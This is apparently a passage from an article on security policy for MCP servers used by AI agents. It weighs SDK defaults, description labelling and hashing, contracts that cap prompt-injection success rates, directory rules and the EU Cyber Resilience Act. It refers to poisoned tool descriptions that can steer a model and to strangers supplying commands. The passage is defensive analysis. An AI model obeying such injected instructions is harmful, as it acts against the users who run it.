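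Deliberately installing a local MCP server is like installing an npm package, in that both let a stranger's code run with the developer's own rights. Defenders of the design can point out that few people would call this a flaw in npm. But the comparison doesn't hold when a web form or the agent itself supplies the command, because the user may never have chosen to install anything. An MCP configuration can also name any program on the machine, so there may be no package index from which a bad one could be withdrawn.

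Browser extensions are closer to what OX Security wants. An extension declares the permissions it needs, and the browser enforces them. The browser's maker can also review extensions in its store and disable harmful ones. MCP servers are harder to confine because many exist to do things a browser extension normally can't, such as editing files or running a build. The comparison also implies a different division of responsibility from OX Security's. The host corresponds to the browser, and the SDK is one component inside it, so most of the work would fall to the makers of products such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. Anthropic would still have a lot of work to do, since it makes Claude Desktop.

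The SDK is hazardous and needs clearer warnings, but most of the vulnerabilities are in products that let strangers supply the command. "Expected behaviour" therefore describes the SDK accurately, but it is a poor reason to refuse every change that would make mistakes less likely.

### What could shift the burden

A safer default in an SDK moves work from many developers to a few maintainers. A ban on duplicate tool names, like Pydantic AI's, would be a good start because it is simple. But safer defaults can break working software, which may be why the TypeScript SDK's maintainers left their new token check off in October 2026.

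Shaikh and Montaruli also want the protocol to require a label that separates descriptive text from instructions, so that hosts can treat the two differently. This could help with honest servers, but a malicious server's author could label instructions as descriptive text. Their proposal that hosts record a hash of each description at first use is more robust because it doesn't rely on the author's honesty after the first connection.

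Contracts could give customers a remedy when a model's resistance to prompt injection declines. A provider could promise a maximum success rate on an agreed set of attacks and repeat the test after every update, though it could not safely promise that injections will never succeed. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, a buyer would need about 300 independent tests without a success, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

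A server's operator can more easily make promises about things it controls, such as giving notice before tool definitions change or fixing serious flaws by a deadline. But a contract binds only those who sign it. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment is more complex than an arrangement between a user and an application, and may cross several organisations. A user who connects a stranger's free server probably has no useful contract with anyone.

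A directory's listing rules can reach developers who would never negotiate a contract. In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Stanley cites Microsoft's planned registry of MCP servers on Windows. Each server would need signed code, declared privileges and a security test, and its developer could not silently change its tool definitions. Such rules work because developers want access to the platform's users. They are probably the fastest of these options, since OpenAI and Anthropic already reject connectors that break their directories' rules. But they don't protect people who install servers from elsewhere.

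Law can impose duties that companies would not accept voluntarily. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, covers software supplied commercially in the EU, wherever its maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties, which begin on 11 December 2027, include secure default settings, checks on third-party components, and security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act would cover a local MCP server that a company sells, and probably a free one that supports the company's paid service. Whether it covers a remote server is less certain, because it applies to remote processing mainly as part of a product from the same manufacturer. A standalone weather server run by an unrelated developer might therefore fall outside the Act.

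The Act doesn't impose a manufacturer's duties on people who publish open-source software without making money from it. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use, as the Agentic AI Foundation arguably does, can count as a "steward", which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities but can't be fined. A company that sells a product built on the SDK has a manufacturer's full duties and must also take care over the components it includes. The SDK's maintainers also hold the product's maker responsible for the result, but the Act adds fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't mention prompt injection. Its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough that it might include a host that lets a poisoned description control the model, but regulators or courts will have to decide.
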